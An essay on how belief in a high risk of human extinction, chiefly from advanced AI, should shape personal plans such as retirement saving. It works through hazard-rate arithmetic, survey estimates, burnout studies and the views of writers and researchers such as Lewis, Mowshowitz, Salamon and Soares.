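# Long-Term Planning and the Value of a Long Future in Responding to Existential Risk

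## Extinction risk, personal plans and the weight of the future

Some people think that humanity may well die out within their lifetimes. They most often fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but people have also worried about nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Philosophers, economists and researchers who work on these dangers have asked how such a belief should affect a person's plans for her own life and the weight anyone should give to the distant future.

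Suppose a thirty-year-old in 2026 thinks human extinction is quite possible and has to decide whether to start paying into a pension. The money would do her the most good at sixty or later. If humanity is extinct by then, she will have given up some enjoyment in her thirties and forties for nothing. If humanity survives and she hasn't saved, she may be poor in old age.

Her decision raises two questions. The first is what she has prudential reason to do, meaning reason that comes from her own interests over her whole life, when she may not live to use her pension. The second is what she morally owes to other people, both those alive now and those who might live later. She could give the pension money to a group that tries to lower the risk, or change career and work on it herself. Answering one question does not settle the other. She may find that saving is prudent and still think she ought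 to give the money away. Or she may decide that extinction would be the worst thing that could ever happen, but not see that as a reason to touch her pension, since her savings have no effect on whether it happens.

### Terms

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out within a stated period. The period matters because a 10% risk over a decade is very different from a 10% risk over a century. Existential risk also includes the chance of any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ended or a future in which people lived on but had lost all control to machines. The distinction matters for pension planning because a person can grow old under a tyranny and may still need money.

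The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year or century, if it has not already happened. The discount rate is the rate at which a benefit counts for less the later it comes. People discount for several reasons. One is pure time preference, which means counting a benefit for less only because it comes later, apart from any doubt that it will come. Someone who prefers a holiday this year to an equally good and equally certain one next year, just because it is sooner, has a pure time preference.

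Suppose a thirty-year-old has no pure time preference, so a good year at seventy matters to her as much as a good year at thirty-one. She still has a reason to discount later benefits if she thinks she may not survive to receive them. At a hazard of 1% a year, a benefit due in one year has a 99% chance of reaching her, and one due in thirty years has about a 74% chance. The expected value of a benefit at sixty is therefore about 74% of the value of the same benefit today. If h is the yearly hazard, a benefit t years away has a weight of (1 − h)^t. At a 1% hazard, she discounts at the same rate as someone who cares 1% less about a benefit for each year of delay, though her only reason is the risk of not surviving. Someone who also had a pure time preference would discount for both reasons, and for small rates the two roughly add up. The same arithmetic applies to the future of humanity as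 a whole, which is why some people argue that a high hazard weakens the case for preventing extinction.

### From a total risk to a yearly hazard

Forecasters usually state a total risk over a decade or a century, and a person who is planning for age sixty has to convert it. The simplest way is to assume that the hazard is the same every year. If the total risk over T years is R, the chance of getting through all T years is 1 − R, and this must equal the chance of getting through one year multiplied by itself T times. So the yearly hazard is

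h = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/T)

and the chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)^n.

At a risk of 10% a decade, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving each decade and a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of surviving three. The equivalent yearly risk is 1.05%, slightly more than 1%, because humanity faces the risk of a later year only if it has survived the earlier ones. The gap is wider for larger risks. A risk of 50% a decade is equivalent to 6.7% a year, while 5% a year would come to only about 40% over the decade.

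These numbers can be compared with ordinary mortality. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) follows a hypothetical group of people who live their whole lives at the death rates of 2024. Their chance of dying within the year is 0.127% at thirty and 0.878% at sixty. Of the 98,027 alive at thirty, 88,595, or 90%, reach sixty.

| Extinction risk | Yearly hazard | Chance that humanity survives 30 years | Age with the same ordinary yearly risk of death | Chance that a thirty-year-old reaches 60 |
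|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | – | 90% |
| 1 in 6 per century | 0.18% | 95% | about 37 | 86% |
| 10% per decade | 1.05% | 73% | about 62 | 66% |
| 50% per decade | 6.7% | 12.5% | 83 to 84 | 11% |

The last column shows the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the 90% chance that she survives everything else, assuming that the two are independent and that ordinary death rates stay the same.

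An extinction risk of one in six per century would more than double her chance of dying in the coming year, but it would lower her chance of reaching sixty by just under five percentage points, from 90.4% to 85.6%. At 10% a decade, the annual extinction risk is about eight times her ordinary risk of death at thirty and somewhat above the ordinary risk at sixty. At 50% a decade, she faces about the same risk each year as someone in their early eighties. The comparison with ordinary death fails in one respect, because after an ordinary death her children can inherit the pension and her colleagues can finish her work, while after an extinction nobody is left to do either.

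Estimates of extinction risk that sound far apart can also be equivalent if the hazard is steady. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises a Business Insider report on six AI safety experts. One of them, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of extinction from AI at 99.9% over the next century unless humanity changes course. Another, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the danger from AI, puts it above 50% within the next decade. A 50% risk in each of ten decades would leave humanity a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving the century, or about 0.1%, which matches Yampolskiy's estimate. Yampolskiy still saves for retirement, while Soares stopped about ten years ago, so the size of the risk cannot be the only reason for their different choices.

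For AI, though, the assumption of a steady hazard is doubtful. Many who fear AI expect most of the danger in the years when companies first build systems far more capable than people. Zvi Mowshowitz, founder of the policy nonprofit Balsa Research, gives a roughly 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime and, according to Mint, places much of it in the next two to twenty years. This view fits the more general time of perils hypothesis, that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. If that is right, the table understates humanity's chance of survival. When a 50% risk falls entirely within the next decade, humanity's chance of surviving thirty years is 50%, instead of the 12.5% it would be if the risk repeated every decade. For a 10% risk, it is 90% instead of 73%. The thirty-year-old therefore needs an estimate of the risk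 after the next ten years as well as during them.

### What experts estimate

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them in December 2024 how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was about 18%. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

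A panel that answered a differently worded question gave lower figures. In May and June 2026, experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Their estimates for extinction should be lower, since it is a more extreme event. Even if the 5% were all extinction risk, the thirty-year-old, who will be 54 in 2050, would be close to the "1 in 6 per century" row of the table.

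Individual estimates vary much more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to Yampolskiy's 99.9%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the optimists' reply that people have usually noticed and fixed such problems in time, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. In a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic experts, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60–80%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that others in the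 poll called the evidence very weak, and that a third group thought nobody knows enough to give a number.

These figures support weaker conclusions than their precision suggests, partly because they often measure different things. The AI Impacts question includes outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which does not necessarily mean that everyone dies. The figures also cover different time spans. A 10% chance of extinction over a century is about 0.1% a year, which is lower than a thirty-year-old's existing risk of dying from accidents and illness. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year.

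Survey results can also depend heavily on who answers. About a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and those at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey to the audience of an event on AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event aren't representative of other groups, but the wording had also changed slightly, and AI had progressed for two years between the surveys.

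AI Impacts tested whether its wording affected the results by randomly assigning researchers to different versions of the question, one of which limited the period to a hundred years. Its *FAQ* gives medians of 5% or 10% for all the versions in 2023. This is reassuring about the wording, but less so about the numbers themselves. The researchers may think that nearly all the risk falls within this century, but many of them may have chosen a small round number regardless of the period.

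There are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the risk at 10–20% over a few decades and has acknowledged that this is a gut feeling, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) objects to the whole practice of giving such estimates because a percentage lends scientific authority to a claim with no data behind it. She is right about the lack of data, but a person who decides to ignore the risk is also assuming a number, and has no better data for zero. The estimates are evidence that many well-informed people take the risk seriously. The thirty-year-old cannot use them to determine whether her hazard is 0.1% or 1% a year, so she has little basis for choosing a plan that makes sense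 at only one of those figures.

### Five positions

People who accept that the risk is real still disagree about what to do, and five positions cover most of the ground.

- Live normally and plan for a long life, because there is a fair chance of having one and because a person who gives up on her future tends to live and work worse.
- Plan on a shorter horizon, because someone who really believes in a high risk soon should bring forward what she most wants to do and put less into what pays off only decades later.
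- Put the far future first, because so many people could live in it that effects on them outweigh effects on present wellbeing in many of today's most important decisions.
- Start from the interests of people alive today, who would lose their lives in an extinction and so have a strong claim to protection, whatever anyone thinks about people who do not yet exist.
- Treat humanity's future as a part of present lives, because much of what people do and care about now would lose its point if nobody were to come after them.

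## The case for living normally and planning for a long life

In 1948, three years after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued that people should live with the atomic bomb as they would have lived in sixteenth-century London, when the plague came almost every year, or in an age when Vikings might land on any night. Even without the bomb, everyone would die, many of them painfully. The bomb added one more cause of early death to a world that already had cancer, air raids and car accidents. Lewis thought people should pull themselves together and get on with working, teaching, listening to music, bathing their children and meeting friends for a drink. He accepted that a bomb might kill them while they were doing these things, but he thought they did not have to let it dominate their minds.

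Lewis's claim about fear is more convincing than his claim about death. Everyone dies eventually, but the thirty-year-old cares about when she will die. At an extinction risk of 10% a decade, she can expect on average to live through about 26 of the 30 years before she turns sixty, even if nothing else could kill her. Losing four years is serious, and comparing her situation to the plague doesn't reduce that loss. Fear is useful only when it leads people to protect themselves, as when Londoners left the city in plague years. Once she has done what she can about the danger, more fear harms her without protecting anyone, whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

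Lewis expected the reply that people feared for civilization more than for themselves. He answered that physics already predicts the end of all life, when the suns run down, so the bomb could only bring the date forward. He thought it mattered far more whether anything exists beyond nature, and argued that something does. His advice about fear doesn't depend on that conclusion. But his answer treats the death of humanity like the death of one person, as certain to come sooner or later, even though "later" could mean hundreds of millions of years. Lewis partly concedes this when he says that passengers on a ship that is bound to sink would still want to know that the boiler might blow up now. They would also want someone to check the boiler, but Lewis says very little about how to prevent the disaster.

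Lewis had come closer to it nine years before in *Learning in War-Time* (1939), a sermon to Oxford students in the first autumn of the Second World War. He agrees that people have a duty to rescue a drowning man, even if they lose their own lives, and that those who live on a dangerous coast should perhaps learn life-saving. But he says that someone who thought and talked of nothing else, and wanted all other activity to stop until everybody could swim, would be a "monomaniac". He takes the same view of war service, which a person may have to die for but should not live for. By this standard, the thirty-year-old could have a strong duty to help prevent extinction and still keep her evenings free.

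Lewis justifies the limit by arguing that only God can claim the whole of a person, so readers who do not share his faith need a different justification. His example is also persuasive partly because few people drown at a time. A rescuer who talked of nothing else would seem less mad if the whole town were in the water.

The sermon also contains advice that weighs against planning for old age. Some of the students saw little point in starting a degree that the war might interrupt. Lewis told them that no scholar ever has time to finish, and that the happiest work comes from someone who "takes his long-term plans somewhat lightly". That is a good reason to study Anglo-Saxon today but not to pay into a pension, and a person who followed Lewis faithfully could reach sixty with no savings. Planning for a long life therefore needs its own justification, separate from the case for living well now.

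### Reasons to plan for a normal future

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz (2023) tries to make the case for living normally. Although he thinks the risk is high, he bases his advice on the claim that "Normal Life is Worth Living", including for people who think catastrophe is very likely soon.

His simplest reason is that a normal future may still happen. In 2023 he thought that developers might run out of training data and ways to improve their systems, or that regulation and other barriers might keep AI out of much of the economy. After three more years of fast progress, a slowdown from lack of data or ideas looks less likely, but humanity might also survive very capable AI.

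Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens, thinks AI could bring serious changes within two to five years (*Personal AI Planning*, 2024). He plans for that at work, but at home he saves money, books dance gigs a year or more ahead and raises his children for roughly the world of the recent past. He reasons that his private choices will have made little difference if AI leaves everyone either rich or dead, and that they matter most if AI turns out to be only about as transformative as the internet.

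This is only partly right. A preparation may help only in the normal world, but a person gives up time or money for it in every world, including the one in which she dies at 45. If she gives the normal world a 50% chance, the preparation's benefit there has to be at least twice what she gives up. At 30%, it has to be more than three times as much. Plenty of preparations pass that test, including basic fitness and most friendships, but some that would have been worthwhile without the risk will fail it. Kaufman himself allows for a few exceptions. He is a bit more willing to put up with his bad wrists, since medicine may soon improve, and he wonders whether he should have kept the money he put into solar panels.

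Mowshowitz's other reasons partly avoid this difficulty, because many of the benefits come soon. One is that spending early has diminishing returns. Suppose the thirty-year-old decides to live as if she had ten years left. Her first long journey might be wonderful, and Mowshowitz advises people to bring forward the things they most want to do. But he thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a day, a week or possibly a month, and eventually feels empty. Even the most alarming forecasts he had seen, with catastrophe likely within the decade, left enough time for debts to come due and neglected health to cause problems. If she takes out a loan due in 2033 and means to repay it, she has to start preparing now, so the loan frees her less than it seems to.

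People get less from each additional thousand they spend in the same year, which is ordinary economics. Mowshowitz's claim that a life of early spending comes to feel empty is his own guess about psychology, and he adds that people differ. Together, these points support having some pleasures earlier, but far from all of them.

Another reason is that being unprepared is stressful long before old age. If she has made no preparations and then begins to suspect that the world will continue, she will worry, and the trouble ahead will limit what she feels able to do. This stress would begin in her thirties, so it matters almost as much even if humanity has only fifteen years left. The amount varies from person to person. Someone who is certain of catastrophe may feel none, and someone who resents every pension payment may find saving more stressful than being unprepared. Mowshowitz has no data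 on how many people are of each kind.

Her choices also affect people who do not share her forecast. Her partner may expect to grow old and need her to be ready for it. An employer may have doubts about a candidate who does not seem to expect a future. Mowshowitz thinks that a person who gives up on normal life gradually loses the ability to relate to others at all. This reason for living normally remains strong even when the risk is high, because it depends partly on what her family and colleagues believe, and many of them may put the chance of extinction near zero.

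The reason most relevant to her judgement is that she may find it hard to admit a mistake. If she has left university and spent her savings because she expects the end by 2030, concluding in 2028 that she was wrong will be very painful, and she will have a motive to avoid looking for evidence that she was. Mowshowitz had watched people around him act on confident beliefs that he thought made little sense and had spread mainly because others nearby held them.

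A conventional life can bias her too. With a mortgage and a settled career, she may prefer not to examine evidence that the risk is high. But wrongly planning for a short life is harder to repair than wrongly planning for a long one, because she can usually find another use for savings she doesn't need in old age but can't recover savings she has already spent.

Some critics treat this ordinary behaviour as proof that people who warn of extinction do not believe what they say. Mowshowitz rightly replies that staking one's finances on a date for extinction takes far more confidence than warning others or working on the problem. If the risk is 10% a decade, it makes sense both to raise the alarm and to expect to be alive in 2036. The criticism does apply to anyone who claims to be sure that the world will end within a few years but still contributes to a pension, unless she has some other use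 for the money.

### Discounting the forecast

Some people make the same plans simply because they doubt the forecast. Religious groups have expected the Day of Judgement many times. Almost nobody foresaw the industrial revolution, and plenty of people thought the internet would not matter. A war between great powers, a terrible pandemic or a breakthrough outside AI could happen before 2100, and nobody knows how such events would change today's estimates. One version of this argument is to divide any such forecast by about five, so that a carefully argued 10% risk this century is treated as 2%.

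A 2% risk is about twice an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, which people manage by wearing a seatbelt. Spread evenly over a century, it comes to 0.02% a year, roughly a sixth of the thirty-year-old's ordinary annual risk of death. If 2% is the right figure, she has little reason to change her plans for her own sake.

The problem with dividing the risk is that surprises can raise it as well as lower it. A war that slowed AI research in one country, for example, might make another rush. Likewise, nobody would divide a 90% chance of survival by five and get 18%. The method works only if catastrophe requires many things to go a particular way and survival is what happens otherwise. Many people who fear AI believe the opposite, that surviving machines much more capable than humans would take unusual skill and luck, so they have no reason to discount the risk this way.

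The discount is also large by forecasters' standards. The philosopher Toby Ord puts existential risk from AI this century at about 10% and says he could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. That gives a range of 3% to 30%, which is entirely above 2%. And someone who has heard the case for caution and still believes the risk is 30% can't use the discount to decide how to live, though she can still use Mowshowitz's reasons.

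### Living well and reducing the risk

The reasons so far mostly concern a person's own interests. Several people who work on extinction risk also argue on moral grounds that a person who looks after her life will do more to prevent the catastrophe.

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, makes the most careful version of this case in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022). She starts with people who told her they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an emergency, and first asks how long the emergency will last. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, meals, exercise and leisure, running up credit card debt or calling in favours from friends. Salamon describes this as borrowing from the future. Somebody with five hours to deal with a problem may be right to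 stay up all night, but somebody with a year will probably achieve more by going to bed.

Salamon also thinks the right response depends on how well people know what would solve the problem. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what she needs, so it may be sensible for her to work very long hours at a mind-numbing job. When nobody has a good idea of what would help, people's general abilities are more likely to be useful than the narrow task they would sacrifice them for. People build those abilities by reading widely, trying new skills, making friends and keeping their homes in order, which is much of what living well involves. Salamon thinks this applies even when time is short.

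She would not be surprised if the period of greatest danger from AI were a couple of years away or more than thirty. She is more confident that people poorly understand how to make AI safe, and she bases most of her argument on that. She would like people who are worried about AI to learn science and engineering, practise finishing projects in groups and become able to trust one another's word. She does not want them to set aside their hopes for love and family, though she says this is probably her hardest opinion to justify.

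An emergency may still justify changing how one lives. A brush with death sometimes shows people what they care about, and fear of AI might do the same. Salamon suggests asking whether the change has increased or reduced a person's general capacity. Someone who has become braver and closer to her friends has likely gained capacity, while someone who lives on stimulants and says she has no time for exercise or textbooks has likely lost it.

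Salamon's analysis gives different answers for different tasks, and some of the answers may have changed since 2022. A researcher who has two weeks to test an AI model before its release has a short deadline and a fairly clear job, so Salamon's principles would allow the researcher to give up some sleep for it. Everyday habits such as sleep and exercise make up for the time they take within weeks or months, but seven years of training in a new science does nothing to reduce the risk if the danger comes in three. The analysis therefore gives people a reason to look after themselves on almost any timetable, but a reason to make long plans only if there is a fair chance that the danger is many years away.

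Holly Elmore plans for such a wait. She leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. She says volunteers often become frustrated with protests because they take a lot of cooperation and start small. The volunteers would rather believe in a post or video that changes many minds in a week. Her own strategy spans three to six years, with some benefits along the way, and people tell her that she cannot be taking the problem seriously. She thinks they are confusing seriousness with panic. People who keep extinction in mind at every moment may feel like they are fighting it, but that feeling does not lower the risk. Elmore suspects that many people get through the work by telling themselves that in three years they will either have succeeded or be dead. She fears that some are so exhausted that they come to see an upside in dying.

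An obvious objection is that Elmore is giving up on scenarios in which the danger arrives within three years. She doubts that the people who panic about this are doing much useful work on it, and says that if nothing they could do would help in time, they should turn to things that take longer. Some arithmetic supports her. Even at an extinction risk of 50% a decade, spread evenly, humanity has a 71% chance of lasting another five years. A plan that takes effect in five years therefore has to be only about 1.4 times as effective as one that takes effect at once, and a well-organised movement could easily beat a hopeful video by that margin. If she thought there was an even chance that events would settle the matter within five years, the plan would have to be twice as effective, which is still a modest requirement.

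Elmore's approach also answers the main complaint against Lewis, that calm about catastrophe leads people to do nothing about it. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychological tools website ClearerThinking.org, made a similar point in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He compared people who fear extinction to a patient who will probably die within a year but can still improve her odds. She can stop denying her illness and then do everything possible to survive. Greenberg calls this acceptance, and he thinks it makes effective action easier because denial and constant terror both get in the way. The interviewer's summary, Rodriguez (2026), describes fear as an alarm that suits short bursts of drastic action but not months or years of work.

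### Evidence on burnout and staying power

Almost all the evidence on how people cope with this kind of work is self-reported. Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and related causes, with about 60 to 110 people answering each question. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The median respondent reported six psychological difficulties. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that 68% had trouble switching off from work, 59% had experienced some burnout, 56% felt guilt and 54% felt anxiety or worry. About half (52%) said that such problems reduced their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

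These numbers are high, but the right baseline for comparison is unclear. People with problems may have been keener to answer, and people who had already quit were probably less likely to see the survey. The published figures do not separate people working on extinction from those working on factory farming. Other ambitious young professionals report similar trouble. In an international survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal Nature, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Short contracts and competition for status could explain much of the strain in both groups. Only 22% of Greenberg's respondents picked fear of death as one of their difficulties, which fits that explanation better than the idea that the thought of extinction is wearing people down.

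The survey gives some support to Mowshowitz's point about other people, since 32% of respondents reported loneliness or isolation and 28% reported relationship difficulties connected to their work. But Greenberg did not compare respondents who had kept up a normal life with those who hadn't. The loneliness could come from working on something that friends find strange, and saving for retirement would not change that.

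*Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?* (Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues, 2026) compares climate activists who carried on with those who stopped. In 2022, the researchers interviewed 18 active and 17 former volunteers in California, whose average age was 24, and recorded the reasons for staying involved and the obstacles that each person mentioned.

| What the activist mentioned | Still active (18) | Had left (17) |
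|---|---|---|
| Burnout or overwork, as an obstacle | 78% | 53% |
| Self-care, as a help | 11% | 41% |
| Breaks of a week or more, as a help | 11% | 35% |
| Clear limits on time, as a help | 39% | 35% |
| Anxiety about the climate, as a motive | 33% | 71% |
| Training from other members, as a help | 56% | 12% |

In the first three rows, people who stayed talked about burnout more often than those who left, and less often about self-care and breaks. This is the opposite of what we would expect if burnout were the main reason people leave and rest the main reason they stay. The most likely explanation is that people begin to rest when they are already struggling, so rest is partly a sign that they are about to leave. Active members may also be more tired because they are still doing the work. The samples are tiny (78% is fourteen people and 53% is nine), and the former members were describing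 their motives from memory. The gap in training, ten people against two, is the hardest to explain by chance, but the researchers counted 61 separate topics, and some large gaps would appear by chance among that many.

Castiglione and colleagues conclude that the stayers differed mainly in believing that the group and its methods could succeed, and in feeling that they belonged to it. Some of the simple counts do not show this difference. Ten people in each group mentioned a general belief that people acting together can make a difference, and nearly everyone in both groups mentioned community. The researchers base their conclusion on a fuller analysis of the interviews, which also covers conflict between members and doubts about strategy. If they are right, the thirty-year-old who wants to last in this work has reason to think at least as much about which colleagues she joins as about how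 many evenings she takes off.

The claim that a constant sense of emergency feels terrible has better support. Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka (2025), in *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria*, interviewed five activists who had stopped or sharply cut back because of stress. All five felt that an immense crisis was under way and that they had no real alternative to activism, and several kept asking why so few others were helping. One said that her whole head was full of crisis. Another thought that climate work is harder than other activism because it has a deadline, and people who expect dangerous AI within a few years also face one. These accounts closely match Elmore's description. But the researchers chose people who had burned out, so the interviews cannot show how many others felt the same urgency and coped. Lord and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 50–60%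 of activists burn out, meaning that accumulated stress forces them to reduce or give up activism, at least temporarily.

Exhausted people do not always lose interest. *Burnout among disability activists in England* (2026) used a standard questionnaire that scores exhaustion and disengagement separately, and the 134 respondents were significantly more exhausted than disengaged. Most of them had long-term health conditions, which may account for some of the exhaustion. The researchers also recruited through activist networks, where they would have found few people who had lost interest and left.

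Activism may also do people good. *The paradox of action* (2026), a study of activism among Black women, cites earlier research in which activists reported more flourishing and vitality than non-activists, along with other work on exhaustion and anxiety. People who are flourishing may have more energy for activism, so the difference does not prove that activism made them flourish. According to Rodriguez, however, some of Greenberg's respondents said they became less anxious once they started doing something concrete about the problem. This is modest evidence against the idea that working on extinction risk is incompatible with living well.

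### Whether a normal life makes people more effective

Mowshowitz tells readers who want to help that they should still live a normal life, because "You will be more effective for it". Salamon and Greenberg say much the same. This belief is convenient for people who feel guilty about taking a holiday, because it lets them think that the holiday helps to prevent extinction. Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, told him that some people in her community distrust talk of sustainability for this reason.

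Nobody seems to have tested the claim directly. A proper test would follow people who work on extinction risk for several years and record their hours, their rest, the quality of their work and whether they quit. The closest evidence is the 52% who told Greenberg that psychological difficulties hurt their effectiveness. They were judging their own output, and some of their difficulties, such as feeling like an impostor, might remain even if they lived normally. Greenberg relies largely on a comparison with athletes, who rest because they want to win. The comparison is reasonable, but a runner knows how long the race is, and people who work on extinction risk have to guess how much time they have. Someone who expects the decisive years to be 2027 and 2028 might think she should already be working as hard as she can.

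The limited evidence available also concerns extremes. It gives some reason to think that years of panic and eighty-hour weeks harm the worker and probably the work. It doesn't show that working forty hours a week achieves more than working fifty-five, or that a hobby is worth the time it takes. Most people who worry about this balance are choosing between moderate options like these.

*A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026) gives a reason to ease off that does not depend on burnout. People who try to reduce existential risk are often unsure whether they are helping or doing harm. Mowshowitz, for instance, warns that people who go into AI to make it safer usually end up making it more powerful. Good judgement then matters more than effort, and trying very hard leaves people less time to reflect and makes them more eager to believe that their work is worthwhile. The argument is strongest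 for people whose work could plausibly backfire, and much weaker for someone improving hospital ventilation against a future pandemic, for example. It also depends on the assumption that effort clouds judgement, whereas long hours sometimes give people the knowledge to see that they were wrong.

Salamon and Mowshowitz both accept possible exceptions to the case for living normally, which is one sign that their view is more than an excuse. Salamon has doubts, but allows that working in ways that reduce long-term capacity may be worth it for a few people with better plans than most. Mowshowitz says he might give different advice about having children to a handful of people who are exceptionally well placed to help.

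Greenberg questions whether people need the excuse at all. He says that someone who believes she must justify everything by its effect on the world will be under great pressure to justify her friendships that way, and will deceive herself. It is more honest to say she has friends because she values them. Rodriguez told him that she had wanted to work eighty-hour weeks because it seemed the most moral thing to do, and had also wanted to be a mother. She chose to have a child and did not claim it would make her better at her job.

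## The case for planning on a shorter horizon

Soares hasn't paid into his 401(k), a tax-favoured retirement account from his time as an engineer at Google, for about ten years. In October 2026 he told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, that he sees a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he also said extinction was not inevitable and that he does everything he can to stop it. He recalled Lewis's hope that the atomic bomb would find people playing tennis, and offered his own version, "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties."

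The case for a shorter horizon is that someone who expects catastrophe soon should move what matters most to her into the years she is likely to have. She should put less into things that pay off only decades later, and if she means to work on the danger, she should start now. People defend this view by appealing to consistency, to the way dying patients rearrange their lives, and to the fact that prevention is useless once the disaster has happened. At its best, the view doesn't call for despair. Soares also told Thompson that people have always lived under the threat of plague and war and can only do their best and try to live well, according to *Google mühendisi '10 yıl içinde hepimiz öleceğiz' diyerek kehanetini açıkladı*, a report on the interview in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

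### Acting on stated beliefs

*You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom's account of hearing a computer science professor tell a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of wiping out humanity in ten years or so. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement and for his children's education, and the professor avoided the questions. In *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, CyrilB (2025) put a similar question to an online forum for people who try to do as much good as they can. After reading a post that said working to prevent an AI catastrophe now takes "only a sense of self-preservation", he asked whether people who believed this were living as if they did.

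If the risk of human extinction is a steady 50% a decade, a pension payment that a thirty-year-old can enjoy only at sixty is worth about an eighth of what it would be worth to her in a safe world. If she believes this and still saves as much as before, she should be able to explain why. She might have a good reason, for example that saving takes little sacrifice or that she would need the money unusually badly if humanity survived. When the safety researcher Steven Adler left OpenAI, he wondered how much to save for retirement and whether humanity would "even make it to that point", according to VICE's *Another OpenAI Researcher Quit—and Said He’s ‘Pretty Terrified’*.

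Some critics ask why people who expect the world to end soon don't take out enormous thirty-year loans. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-author and the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answer in MIRI's *What does it do to your daily life* that no bank would lend to someone who planned to spend the money on luxury or on warning the world and expected to be dead before repaying it. They add that they are not willing to lie to get the loan.

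The loan is also a worse deal than it sounds. On an ordinary thirty-year loan at 6%, a borrower starts repaying in the first month. If the world ended after ten years, she would have repaid $72 of every $100 she borrowed and come out only $28 ahead. If it didn't end, she would owe another $144 over the next twenty years. Even someone who thought the two outcomes equally likely would have to value early spending very highly to take the loan. Consistency requires her to act differently only where her belief changes which option is best, and her belief doesn't make this loan a good option.

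### Six researchers and their savings

Business Insider's November 2026 report on six AI safety researchers is a small test of whether people with high estimates act on them. The details below come from Mint and imerazante.gr, a Greek news site whose account of the report is fuller.

| Researcher | Stated risk from AI | Period | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger, head of the nonprofit Evitable | Extinction, above 50% | Possibly the next five years | Spends no time planning for retirement |
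| Nate Soares | Extinction, above 50% | The next ten years | Stopped about ten years ago |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Catastrophe or extinction, about 70% | His lifetime, much of it in the next 2 to 20 years | Largely what he would do anyway |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Extinction, 99.9% unless humanity changes course | The next century | Pays in the maximum |
| Adam Gleave, head of the research nonprofit FAR.AI | Catastrophe or extinction, 15% | Several decades, with 5% in the next few years | Saves more because of AI |
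| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | A disaster on the scale of Covid-19, quite likely without precautions; extinction possible | Five years for the disaster | No change |

The percentages alone are a poor guide to what these people do. Yampolskiy saves, and Gleave, who gives the lowest figure, has also changed how much he saves, but by increasing it.

Their dates are a slightly better guide. Krueger and Soares both think that the chance of extinction within ten years could be above 50%. Soares has stopped saving, and Krueger spends no time planning for retirement, though he may still save. The pattern is suggestive, but it is easy to find one among six people after seeing their answers. The dates also leave a good deal unexplained. If Mowshowitz's 70% covered the next twenty years at a steady hazard, he would face a 45% risk in the first ten, which isn't far below Soares's figure.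 On the same assumption of a steady hazard, Yampolskiy's estimate implies a risk of about 50% a decade.

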